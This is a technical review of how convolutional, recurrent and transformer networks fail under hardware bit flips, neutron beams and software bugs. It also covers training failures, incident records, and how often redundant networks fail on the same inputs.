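Researchers can rarely test every bit, so they test a random sample. VGG16, an image-recognition CNN, has about 135 million weights. At 16 bits each, that is more than two billion bits to flip for every test image. *TreeFI* (2026) improves the sampling by grouping values that respond similarly to flips, since the same flip can be harmless in one value and serious in another.

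Simulations usually flip one bit at a time, but a real radiation strike can flip several. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes that about a third of strikes flip more than one bit, with an average of 2.65 bits per strike. Some simulations also use fault rates far above those in real data centers, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) acknowledges that its own tests do so. Tests at such high rates can show what makes a network fail, but not how often it will fail in practice.

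The alternative is to put a working chip in a neutron beam. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, did this with graphics processors running several CNNs. The beam was roughly a billion times as intense as the natural neutron flux at sea level, which is about 13 neutrons per square centimeter per hour. Dividing the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimeter gives the cross-section σ, an area that measures how easily neutrons cause errors. The failure rate at sea level is then

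FIT = σ × 13 × 10⁹.

To make this scaling valid, the researchers kept errors below one per 1,000 runs, so that two faults would rarely hit the same run.

Beam tests expose the whole chip, including control circuits that software can't reach, but they don't reveal where a fault began. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore combined beam tests with simulation. Earlier studies had found that a single upset in the circuits that manage parallel work can corrupt all 32 calculations in a group. For the object detector YOLOv3, a simulation that included such faults produced nearly the same share of serious errors as the beam. Simulating only single-bit flips understated that share by a factor of 3.5 with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 with 32-bit numbers.

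Crashes were more common than silent errors for every CNN tested in the beam. On one of the processors, two of the CNNs had silent error rates more than ten times that of a third CNN. The researchers attribute this to the two networks' complexity. Error-correcting memory reduced silent errors by only 14 to 22 percent. It does not protect the arithmetic circuits, and some of the memory errors it corrected would have been harmless anyway.

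### Convolutional and GRU networks with flipped weights

*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) compared CNNs and a recurrent network directly. The software, also called Ares, flipped random bits in the stored weights of six trained networks. The flips stayed in place throughout each test, as they would with defective memory cells. For a fully connected network, in which every input to a layer has its own weight for every output, the simulated error rates differed from measurements on a real chip by 12 percent on average.

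| Network | Task | Fully connected weights | Convolutional weights | GRU weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNetFC | handwritten digits | 270,000 | – | – |
| LeNetCNN | handwritten digits | 9,500 | 590,000 | – |
| CF-VGG | small photos, 10 classes | 270,000 | 7.6 million | – |
| VGG16 | photos, 1,000 classes | 120 million | 15 million | – |
| ResNet50 | photos, 1,000 classes | 2 million | 23 million | – |
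| TiGRU | spoken digits | 10 million | – | 143,000 |

The researchers recorded the highest bit error rate at which each network made no more mistakes than it did without bit errors. When all six networks used the same 16-bit format, this limit ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for LeNetCNN. Both are CNNs, so tolerance varied about 1,500-fold within one family.

Most of this gap comes from size. VGG16 has 135 million weights, or 2.16 billion bits, so its limit corresponds to about 9 flipped bits. LeNetCNN has about 600,000 weights, or 9.6 million bits, so its limit corresponds to about 58. Measured in flipped bits, LeNetCNN's limit is only about 7 times as high. The tasks could explain some of the rest, since VGG16 chooses among 1,000 classes and LeNetCNN among ten.

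An engineer choosing a network for a particular chip should still look at the uncorrected rates, because a larger network has more places where a fault can occur. The correction is useful for judging whether convolution itself makes a network fragile.

Beyond this limit, accuracy generally fell more gradually when Reagen and colleagues damaged fully connected and GRU layers than when they damaged convolutional ones. However, VGG16 and ResNet50 are both CNNs, and the blocks of layers in VGG16 had the most gradual decline of all, while those in ResNet50 had the steepest. TiGRU, the only recurrent network in the study, is a weak test of recurrence because about 99 percent of its weights are in its fully connected layers.

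Weight reuse may explain part of the pattern. A convolutional filter applies the same weight at every position in an image, so one faulty weight damages many results, while a fault in a single intermediate result affects far fewer. Reagen and colleagues offer this as an intuitive reason why the intermediate results of the two largest CNNs tolerated error rates up to 50 times as high as their weights did. The same reasoning could explain why convolutional layers are more fragile than fully connected ones, but it doesn't explain the GRU's gradual decline, because a GRU also reuses its weights at every time step, and the recordings in this test had 254 steps.

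In a small CNN with one-bit weights, *Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2023) also found convolutional layers more susceptible to bit flips than fully connected layers. It did not compare either type with recurrent layers.

### Number formats, retraining and depth

Changing how the weights are stored can affect fault tolerance as much as changing the network. Switching LeNetFC from the 16-bit format to an 8-bit one with half the range made it ten times as tolerant. In a 2020 follow-up, *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues kept the number of bits the same and changed only how they represent negative numbers. In the usual encoding, flipping the sign bit turns a small positive weight such as 0.01 into a large negative one, while in the alternative it turns 0.01 into −0.01. The alternative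 encoding raised the tolerable error rate by up to ten times across the same kinds of network, including the GRU.

Pyne and colleagues also trained 20 copies of one CNN with identical settings but different random starts. The error rates the copies could tolerate differed by up to fivefold. After correcting for size, VGG16 and LeNetCNN still differ sevenfold, which is not much larger than the difference chance can produce between copies of a single design. Engineers who retrain a network may have to retest its fault tolerance.

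Li, Hari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about number formats in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective on their influential 2017 study of faults in CNN chips. In the 2017 study, silent error rates varied more with the number format than with the network. Between two 32-bit fixed-point formats, the one with the larger range had a rate 260 times as high. The failure rates they estimated for chips of the time exceeded what safety standards suggest.

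The retrospective also lists estimates of c, the chance that a fault changes the output. For six CNNs from one study, all with 8-bit numbers and faults in the intermediate results, c ranged from 0.0015 for VGG19 to 0.008 for AlexNet. For a CNN called NiN in an earlier study, c was 0.0162 with 32-bit numbers and 0.0028 with 16-bit ones. The two formats of NiN thus differed about as much as the highest and lowest of the six CNNs, by a factor of between five and six. All of these networks are convolutional, so the figures don't show how recurrent networks would compare.

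Researchers disagree about whether depth matters. In a simple model by Bacellar and colleagues, each layer multiplies the incoming squared error by λ² and adds a new error ν from its own flipped bits. After L layers, the squared error is

ν (1 − λ²ᴸ) / (1 − λ²).

If each layer multiplies the existing error by λ and adds independent error with variance ν, the total variance never exceeds about 5.3ν when λ = 0.9, however deep the network, but reaches about 66,000ν after 50 layers when λ = 1.1. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) found that relative errors stayed nearly constant from layer to layer and concluded that depth has no direct influence. This finding is compatible with the calculation if the layers in those networks dampened existing errors enough to offset the new ones.

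### Faults in LSTMs

Vasquez, LeCompte and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Error Resilience Analysis of LSTM Networks*, tested four LSTM networks that predict whether a film review is positive. Without faults, each classified about 86.5 percent of the test reviews correctly. The researchers flipped 1, 10 or 20 bits in one part of a network at a time and repeated each test 100 times with randomly chosen bit positions.

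They report detailed results for the most complex design, which has stacked layers that read each review in both directions. When they flipped 20 exponent bits in the first forward-reading layer, average accuracy fell to 59.22 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test was deliberately severe. If the flips are spread evenly over the eight exponent bits, at least one of the 20 has a 93 percent chance of hitting the top bit. In a real memory, only a quarter of random flips would land in the exponent.

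An error-correcting code raised accuracy in this test to 77.34 percent. The code stores three check bits for every four exponent bits, enough to locate and reverse a single flip. Vasquez and colleagues put the check bits in the least significant digits of each weight, so the network needed no extra memory and lost almost no accuracy. Accuracy returned to nearly its full level for most of the other layers they protected. But the protected networks took two to three times as long to run.

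The layer directly after the table that converts words into numbers tended to be the most vulnerable part, and the small output layer was also extremely sensitive. The table itself was barely affected, which Vasquez and colleagues attribute to its many weights. However, the comparison favors large parts, because 20 bit flips are a much higher error rate in a small layer than in a large one. In real use, the table would have more bit flips than the output layer.

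This study included no CNNs, so it can't show whether LSTMs are more or less fragile than CNNs. Vasquez and colleagues conclude that LSTMs have similar weaknesses to other networks because they use the same 32-bit format.

Sraw and Deepak (2021), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems*, compared an LSTM with three other networks. The LSTM classified voices, and the other three classified images, detected objects and generated images. They ran the networks on a reprogrammable chip and injected a random one-bit error into the hardware, with 20,000 runs for each network. More than 90 percent of the errors had no effect, but errors affected the other three networks about 5 to 7 times as often as the LSTM.

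Sraw and Deepak attribute this to the LSTM's small size. It used less of the chip's memory and computing capacity, so a random error was more likely to hit a part it wasn't using. Here size affects the result even though every network received the same number of errors.

The tasks also affect what counts as an error. An object detector outputs the position and type of every object, so its output can change in more ways than an image classifier's short list of likely labels. With 16 errors per run, about 70 percent of the object detector's results changed, compared with about 35 percent for the image classifier, although both are CNNs. An engineer who can do a job with a small LSTM may gain some protection from hardware faults, but a small CNN might offer the same protection.

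### Vision transformers and ResNets

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared transformers and CNNs more closely, on the same task. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, they tested four vision transformers and two ResNets on 10,000 photos, with all six networks using 8-bit numbers. They flipped bits in the results of multiplications and additions, not in the stored weights. Their bit error rates are therefore shares of all the bits the network computes, so they can't be compared directly with those from Ares.

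ResNet18 began to lose accuracy at an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the transformers Swin-T and CaiT at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. At higher rates, the ResNets' accuracy dropped quickly to zero, while the transformers' accuracy generally declined more smoothly. The threefold gap is small compared with the differences within the CNN family, but model size probably doesn't explain it, because the transformers need more computation, according to Xue and colleagues, and so would experience more flips than the ResNets at the same error rate.

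Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights between 0 and 1, is part of the explanation. However large a corrupted score becomes, its weight can't exceed 1. Xue and colleagues protected one part of each network at a time from faults and measured how much accuracy recovered. The feed-forward layers, which process each image patch separately after attention, were the most fragile. Softmax and the transformers' other nonlinear functions also contributed more to accuracy loss than the simpler ones in ResNets did.

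### Faults in large language models

Chai and colleagues tested six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights by flipping bits in the instructions that ran on a graphics processor. They counted any crash or any change in the output text as abnormal. On average, one fault caused an abnormal result in 21.7 percent of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6 percent. If each fault had acted independently, the chance for eight would have been

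1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 85.9 percent.

The near-perfect match suggests that the faults rarely compounded or canceled each other.

Crashes were common, as they were for the CNNs in the neutron beam, largely because flips in memory addresses sent the program to invalid locations. The rate of silent errors depended heavily on which bit flipped. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, flipping the top exponent bit caused a silent error in 23 to 24 percent of runs, while flipping low-order bits caused one in less than 1 percent.

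Within each of the three model families, the larger model had fewer abnormal results overall, but in tests on six tasks, it was less reliable in 11 of the 18 comparisons. These task results are weak evidence because the researchers used only one example for each task. A model may be much more fragile on some inputs than on others, and testing thousands of fault positions on a single input doesn't show that variation.

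### How the choice of test inputs changes the failure rate

Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, measured how much the inputs affect reliability. They ran two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, in a neutron beam. For each photo, they calculated the model's confidence as the probability of its first choice minus that of its second. They compared the 32 photos with the lowest confidence, the 32 with the highest, and two random sets of 32. The first two groups included only photos that the models classified correctly when there were no faults.

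For the low-confidence photos, the average cross-section for faults that changed the predicted class was 8.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², or about 10.7 FIT at sea level by the formula above. For the random photos, the rate was about 1.9 FIT with Swin and 0.7 FIT with ViT. On average, the failure rate was 7.8 times as high for the low-confidence photos as for the random ones, and in one comparison it was 22 times as high. When two classes have nearly equal scores, even a small error can change which one the model predicts.

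The exact ratios are uncertain because few failures occurred. At the average exposure of 3.33 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimeter, the cross-sections correspond to about 27 failures for each low-confidence set, 5 for each random Swin set and 2 for each random ViT set. But a much larger simulation supports the main result. When Ahmadilivani and colleagues injected faults across all correctly classified photos in the test collection, more than half of the faults changed the answer for photos in the lowest confidence range, compared with averages over all these photos of 4.5 percent for ViT and 2.7 percent for Swin.

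Ahmadilivani and colleagues conclude that testing a network on randomly chosen inputs can severely understate its vulnerability. A large random sample would give a fair average for the collection it comes from, but a set of 32 can easily miss the rare photos on which the network is most fragile. Even a large sample will understate the failure rate if ambiguous inputs are more common among those the system receives in use than in the collection.

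The choice of inputs and method can also affect which network appears to fail less often. ViT had a lower failure rate than Swin in the beam test with random photos, but a higher one in the simulation. Neither beam study tested a recurrent network, so their FIT rates can't be used to compare recurrent networks with CNNs.

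## Bug reports, failed training runs and incident records

The experiments described so far measured failures under conditions that researchers chose. People have also reported failures from their own work, and these reports can reveal mistakes that nobody would have thought to test for. But the number of reports depends on how many people use each kind of network and how often they report problems, as well as on how often the networks fail.

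### Bugs that developers report

Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) made an early large count of deep learning bugs in *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*. They examined 2,716 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 500 code changes with "fix" in their titles on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Each post or change involved one of five neural network libraries. The posts yielded 415 bugs and the code changes 555. About 26 percent of the Stack Overflow bugs were in the data, often because nobody had cleaned or checked it, and more than 66 percent of the Stack Overflow bugs crashed the program.

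The study sorted bugs by library, type, cause and effect, but not by architecture, so it can't show whether CNNs or RNNs have more of them. Its results also depend strongly on where the bugs were reported. Among bugs in programs that used the Keras library, changes to the library's commands caused 7 percent of those on Stack Overflow and 51 percent of those on GitHub. For TensorFlow, the figures were 9 and 58 percent. Islam and colleagues concluded that the two sites show similar patterns, because a statistical test found no significant difference for most causes. But each test compared only five percentages with five others, which is too few to detect even gaps this large.

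The list of bugs was also incomplete, as one would expect from Islam and colleagues' survey method. *An Annotation-based Approach for Finding Bugs in Neural Network Programs* describes a tool that generates tests automatically. In 2021, its developers ran the tool on projects from the earlier study. It reproduced 63 of the known bugs and found 31 more that crashed the programs, so about a third of the bugs it found were missing from the original list.

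Bugs that don't crash a program are probably even easier to miss. A crash produces an error message that a developer can paste into a question, whereas a badly built network may just seem to have a hard task. Researchers don't agree on how common these silent bugs are. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues, 2024) cites Islam and colleagues among the studies that found more silent bugs than crashes, but the Stack Overflow figures in Islam and colleagues' study show the opposite.

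### Why twice as many reports doesn't mean twice as many faults

A more recent study does give numbers for CNNs and RNNs, although its subject was attention. For *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the forums of the model-sharing site Hugging Face for words such as "attention" and "transformer". They found 861 reports from 2021 to 2024. Removing general discussions, duplicates and reports with too little detail left 555 faults from 96 projects. Two researchers independently labeled each fault's faulty component, symptom and cause, then grouped the faults by component.

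About 52 percent of the faults involved parts that only attention networks have. The largest group, a quarter of these, concerned attention masks, which stop a network from using certain parts of its input, such as words it has yet to predict. To check that these categories were new, Jahan and colleagues searched for faults in older kinds of network, using words such as "conv2d" and "lstm", and found 1,135. They examined a sample of 384, of which 230 concerned CNNs, 115 RNNs and 39 hybrids. None fitted the attention categories, which was almost guaranteed because a network without attention can't have a fault in its attention mask.

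The sample contains exactly twice as many CNN faults as RNN faults. To see why this says little about which family has more faults, let N be the number of projects that use an architecture, f the average number of faults per project, and r the chance that a fault ends up in the sample. The expected number of faults in the sample is N × f × r, so the ratio of faults per project is roughly

f(CNN) / f(RNN) = (230 / 115) × N(RNN) / N(CNN) × r(RNN) / r(CNN).

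Only the first fraction is known, because nobody counted the CNN and RNN projects in use or measured how often their faults get reported. If we assume for now that r is the same for both, the two invented sets of usage figures in the table give opposite rankings.

| | CNN projects | RNN projects | Sampled CNN faults per 1,000 projects | Sampled RNN faults per 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
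| Case A | 23,000 | 5,750 | 10 | 20 |
| Case B | 11,500 | 11,500 | 20 | 10 |

In case A, CNNs are four times as common as RNNs and have half as many faults per project. In case B, the two are equally common and CNNs have twice as many faults per project as RNNs. Unequal reporting can also reverse the ranking. If an RNN fault in case B were only a quarter as likely to enter the sample as a CNN fault, RNNs would actually have twice as many faults per project as CNNs.

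A larger sample wouldn't solve this. Jahan and colleagues chose 384 faults to get a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but that margin describes how well the sample represents the 1,135 faults they found, not the faults that developers fixed without telling anyone.

The architecture labels are uncertain too. A search for "conv2d" finds programs that contain a convolutional layer, even if the fault is elsewhere. Jahan and colleagues include exploding gradients in Mamba-2 among the causes of attention faults, although Mamba-2 is a state-space model without attention layers. Many reports also leave out the network's design. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, reproduced 148 of 165 reported bugs, and only about 65 percent of the reproducible reports described the network.

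### Typical bugs in each family

Bug reports are more useful for showing what tends to go wrong in each kind of network. In CNNs, many bugs involve layer settings. Manke and colleagues developed a tool that checks for an unsuitable number of filters, too little shrinking of the image between layers, and too few or too many convolutional layers. In one Stack Overflow post, a developer asked why a CNN was inaccurate on both training and test images. The program hadn't crashed, so its output didn't identify the cause. The network had two convolutional layers and had to learn 15 classes from 15 images per class. Another user recommended more images and a third convolutional layer.

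RNNs can fail in additional ways because they carry a state through time. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes bugs that delayed a project on recurrent networks that learn by trial and error. In one case, the program accidentally passed no hidden state to the recurrent layer. The library filled in zeros instead of reporting an error, and the gradients exploded. In another, the library required data with the time steps first, and reshaping the data to fit scrambled the sequences.

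Sequences of different lengths also cause trouble. Programs usually pad short texts with a filler value to make all texts the same length, then mask the filler so the network ignores it. Islam and colleagues describe an LSTM program that had low accuracy. Its table of word vectors had a row for every word but none for the filler.

Some bugs in sequence models appear only on long inputs. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit of attention, state-space and hybrid models, found a defect that did not appear on sequences of up to 257 steps. The auditors' first tests used 48 steps and would have missed it. They recommend testing on sequences longer than any chunk, window or filter in the model, because shorter ones may never run the faulty code.

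These categories overlap. Data with the wrong shape can break any network, and transformers can mishandle stored information too. When a transformer generates text, it usually keeps the keys and values of earlier words in a cache. Jahan and colleagues describe a version of BERT that reused this cache but didn't update the positions of new words, so it gave wrong outputs without any warning. Faults in managing the cache made up about 8 percent of the attention faults they studied.

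Bug-finding tools may also cover CNNs better than RNNs. Manke and colleagues' tool found 57 of 75 bugs in 40 programs, compared with 17 for an earlier tool, but it handles only CNNs and fully connected networks. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) offers two ways to monitor a network during training. One of them, which requires translating the program into a special form, supports convolutional layers but not recurrent ones. A survey based on such tools would find few bugs in RNNs even if RNNs had many.

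### Failed training runs

Studies of failed training runs can avoid part of the missing-denominator problem, because researchers can count the networks that trained normally as well as those that didn't. *AUTOTRAINER* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) presents software that monitors training, detects common problems and tries to repair them. It checks for vanishing and exploding gradients, an error that swings up and down, very slow progress, and dead units, whose ReLU always outputs zero. A dead unit's gradient is also zero, so training can't revive it.

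The researchers tested the software on 495 networks, of which 262 had at least one problem. They reported results by dataset, but each dataset used only one kind of network, so we can add up the results for each architecture. In *An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training* (2022), Zhang, Shen and colleagues later extended the collection to 701 networks and the software to eight kinds of problem.

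| Network | 2021: networks | 2021: with a problem | Extended: networks | Extended: with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 197 | 84 (43%) | 255 | 140 (55%) |
| RNN | 104 | 59 (57%) | 162 | 90 (56%) |
| Fully connected | 194 | 119 (61%) | 284 | 192 (68%) |

In the 2021 collection, training problems were 14 percentage points more common in RNNs than in CNNs. If the networks were random samples, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so the gap would be statistically significant. In the extended collection, the gap almost disappeared. The extension added a net 58 CNNs and 58 RNNs, of which 56 CNNs and 31 RNNs had problems.

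The percentages depend on which networks the researchers gathered, because the networks weren't random samples. Most of those in the first collection came from reports of faulty models, and the extended collection includes some CNNs chosen to show the damage that training problems do. The three new kinds of problem, such as data not scaled to a suitable range, also changed what counted as a failure.

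CNNs and RNNs had similar kinds of problems in the 2021 collection. Slow progress accounted for 49 of the 98 problems in CNNs and 38 of the 72 in RNNs. Vanishing or exploding gradients accounted for about a third in each family (32 in CNNs and 26 in RNNs). Seven of the CNN problems were dead units. The results list none for RNNs, which usually use activation functions other than ReLU.

An RNN multiplies many more Jacobians on a long sequence, so theory might suggest a larger difference in gradients, but the choice of activation function also matters. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021), which tested another debugging tool on some of the same networks, attributes their frequent vanishing gradients to the many layers with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activation functions. Engineers can use these functions in any architecture, and the tool also found vanishing gradients in the fully connected networks.

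Chance can also affect whether training fails. Zhang and colleagues trained one 34-layer network 100 times on handwritten digits with the same settings. Dead units ruined 80 of the runs, which reached an average accuracy of 11 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The other 20 averaged 85 percent. For the extended study, the researchers trained each network five times, but a problem that occurs in one run out of five would still have about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of appearing in none of them.

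In the 2021 study, the software repaired 309 of 316 problems and raised the average accuracy of the repaired networks from 32 to 80 percent. Few of these failures would have reached users, because an engineer wouldn't release a network with 32 percent accuracy.

### Incidents, recalls and crashes

Records of harm caused by products in use are closer to what regulators care about, but it can be hard to establish which part of a system caused an incident. Jahan and colleagues give two examples of attention faults from February 2024, when ChatGPT produced nonsense and Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate pictures of people. They attribute the pictures to miscalculated attention weights. Google said instead that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where this made no sense. If Google is right, the cause was a decision about training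 that could have affected other architectures too.

Shah and colleagues also mention the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made her path harder to predict. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Knowing the architecture of the vehicle's neural networks would not have revealed either design fault.

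The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, comes closest to recording architecture. One of its labeling schemes, Goals, Methods and Failures, covers what a system was for, which technology it used (a CNN, for example) and what went wrong technically. The scheme separates technologies known to have been involved from those that are only likely, which is necessary because news reports rarely describe a network's design. A "likely" label is an informed guess based on the task. If annotators assume that most image systems use CNNs, a count of these labels will partly measure how many incidents involve images.

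US records of medical-device recalls have no field for neural network architecture. An entry gives the product, the manufacturer's reason for the recall and a broad cause determined by the Food and Drug Administration, such as "software design". It usually also gives the number of units on the market, which is useful for calculating failure rates but is available only for recalled products. Comparing convolutional and recurrent networks would also require the number of similar devices that were not recalled, and the architecture of every device in both groups.

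Reports of crashes involving automated vehicles in the US have no such field either. They record the vehicle, the circumstances of the crash and whether the automated system was on. They also have a field for the software version, which companies can withhold from the public as confidential. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes the reports, warns that it does not adjust the counts for the number of vehicles on the road or the miles they drive. A company with a large fleet may therefore report more crashes than a more dangerous competitor with a small one.

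Neither the recall records nor the crash records have a dedicated field for network architecture, although a free-text description may occasionally mention it. Nobody can therefore use these records to calculate a failure rate for CNNs or RNNs, per input or per hour, or even the share of recorded failures that involved each family.

### What better records would need to contain

Calculating such rates would require records of both failures and ordinary use. For each failure, the record would need to state:

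- the task and the requirement that the system broke;
- the version of the system, and the architecture of each network in it;
- whether investigators traced the failure to a network, the surrounding software, the hardware or the way people used the system.

The manufacturer would also have to record the number of inputs or hours of operation for each version in service, including those that never failed. Ideally, it would break these figures down by conditions such as day and night. Everyone would need to use the same definition of failure and look equally hard for failures.

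Suppose two obstacle detectors for the same kind of train had such records. Detector A, a CNN, failed 12 times in 40 million images, and detector B, a CNN with recurrent layers, failed 9 times in 10 million. A has more failures, but its rate is 0.3 per million images and B's is 0.9. If both had the same underlying rate and the failures were independent, B would account for 9 or more of the 21 failures only about 1.4 percent of the time. The records would therefore be good evidence that B is less reliable under the recorded conditions.

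It would still be evidence about two products. Blaming B's recurrent layers would require similar records from many detectors of each design.

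## Whether different architectures fail on the same inputs

Some engineers run two networks side by side so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Failure rates alone can't show whether this will work. If two networks each fail on 2 percent of inputs, they might fail on the same inputs, so that the second adds nothing, or on entirely different ones, so that at least one is always right. Pairing a CNN with an RNN is better than pairing two equally good CNNs only if the mixed pair fails together less often.

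### How often two networks fail together

If p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' failure rates per input, the share of inputs on which both fail is

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here r is the correlation between the two networks' failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the networks fail on exactly the same inputs. If each network fails on 2 percent of inputs and r = 0.5, the fraction on which both fail is 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0196 = 0.0102, or 1.02 percent. That is about 25 times the 0.04 percent expected under independence. The second network is correct on about half of the inputs where the first fails, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect 98 percent.

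Failures can be correlated simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 10 percent of images are foggy and that each of two networks fails on 19.1 percent of those and on 0.1 percent of the rest. Each then fails on 2 percent overall. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, both networks fail on the same image about 0.36 percent of the time, roughly nine times the 0.04 percent expected if their failures were fully independent.

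The effect of a joint failure depends on how the system combines the two networks' outputs. If a train brakes when either network detects an obstacle, it fails to brake for an obstacle only when both networks miss it, but it also brakes for either network's false alarms. A system can instead compare the two outputs and switch to a safe state when they differ, so that only identical wrong answers go unnoticed.

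### Lessons from independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same question before neural networks were widely used. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Its expected benefit depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected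 from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

Some pairs overlapped far more than that. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so if their failures were independent, the two programs would be expected to share only 0.3 failures. Their correlation r is about 0.59, the highest value possible when one program fails almost three times as often as the other.

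The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe did not come from the specification. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends it. Knight and Leveson had not claimed that the method never works, only that it may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests.

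Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on about one input in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

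The same problem affects programs written by AI. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems and simulated votes among the resulting programs. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Yet these same-model groups were more reliable overall, at 94 percent, probably because the strongest models supplied more of them. A group of good programs with similar faults can therefore be more reliable than a more varied group of weaker ones.

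### Shared errors in image classifiers

Researchers often measure the overlap between two classifiers' errors with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare CNNs with each other and with people. Two classifiers agree on an input, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong. If c is the share of inputs on which they agree, and e is the share expected from two independent classifiers with the same failure rates, then

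κ = (c − e) / (1 − e), where e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Subtracting e matters because accurate classifiers agree on most inputs even if their failures are independent. The two networks in the example above would agree on 96.08 percent of inputs if they failed independently, but they agree on 98.04 percent, so κ = 0.0196 / 0.0392 = 0.5, the same as r. The two statistics are always equal when the failure rates are equal, and in that case an engineer can use a published kappa as r in the formula for joint failures.

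Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 CNNs on unusual pictures, such as line drawings, silhouettes and objects covered in the texture of something else. CNNs from the same design family made somewhat more similar errors on average, but the overlap was high across families too. The highest kappa on the line drawings, 0.793, was between two CNNs from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

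The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system. It combines convolution with recurrent connections, so it belongs to both families. On 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, its kappa with ResNet-50, an ordinary CNN, was 0.711. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, and the kappa between a person and either network was below 0.07.

If a kappa of 0.711 also held for two networks that each fail on 2 percent of inputs, both would fail on 1.43 percent of inputs. The second network would then catch fewer than a third of the first one's failures. With a kappa of 0.068, the value for ResNet-50 and people, a network and a person who each fail on 2 percent of inputs would both fail on only 0.17 percent. That person would be a much better check on the network than a second network. These numbers are only illustrative, because the pictures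 were chosen to be difficult and kappa could be different on the inputs a product receives.

Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each classifier gives. If one network labels a cat as a dog and the other labels it as a chair, kappa counts this as agreement, although a system that compares outputs would detect the difference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and proposes a measure that counts different mistakes as disagreement.

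### Changing the architecture or the training

Changing the architecture is only one way to make two networks' errors differ. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other image classifiers of similar accuracy (74 to 78 percent). They measured how often exactly one network in each pair was right. This share was smallest when the second network differed only in its random initialization. It was larger when the training settings differed, and larger again for differences in architecture, training objective and training data, in that order.

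Changing the architecture therefore made errors differ more than retraining the same design did, but less than changing what the network learned from. This held even though the 17 alternative architectures included vision transformers. None of the named designs was recurrent. The evidence on the training objective is limited because it comes from only two models, and the models that differed most from ResNet-50 tended to have both a new objective and new data.

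A likely reason is that networks trained on the same data can learn the same misleading patterns, as *Planning for Mistakes* points out. If most wolves in the training photos stand in snow, a CNN and a transformer can both learn to call a dog in snow a wolf, while a network trained on other photos may not. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP, which was trained on a separately collected set of images, did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on nature. They found no such split by subject when only the architecture changed.

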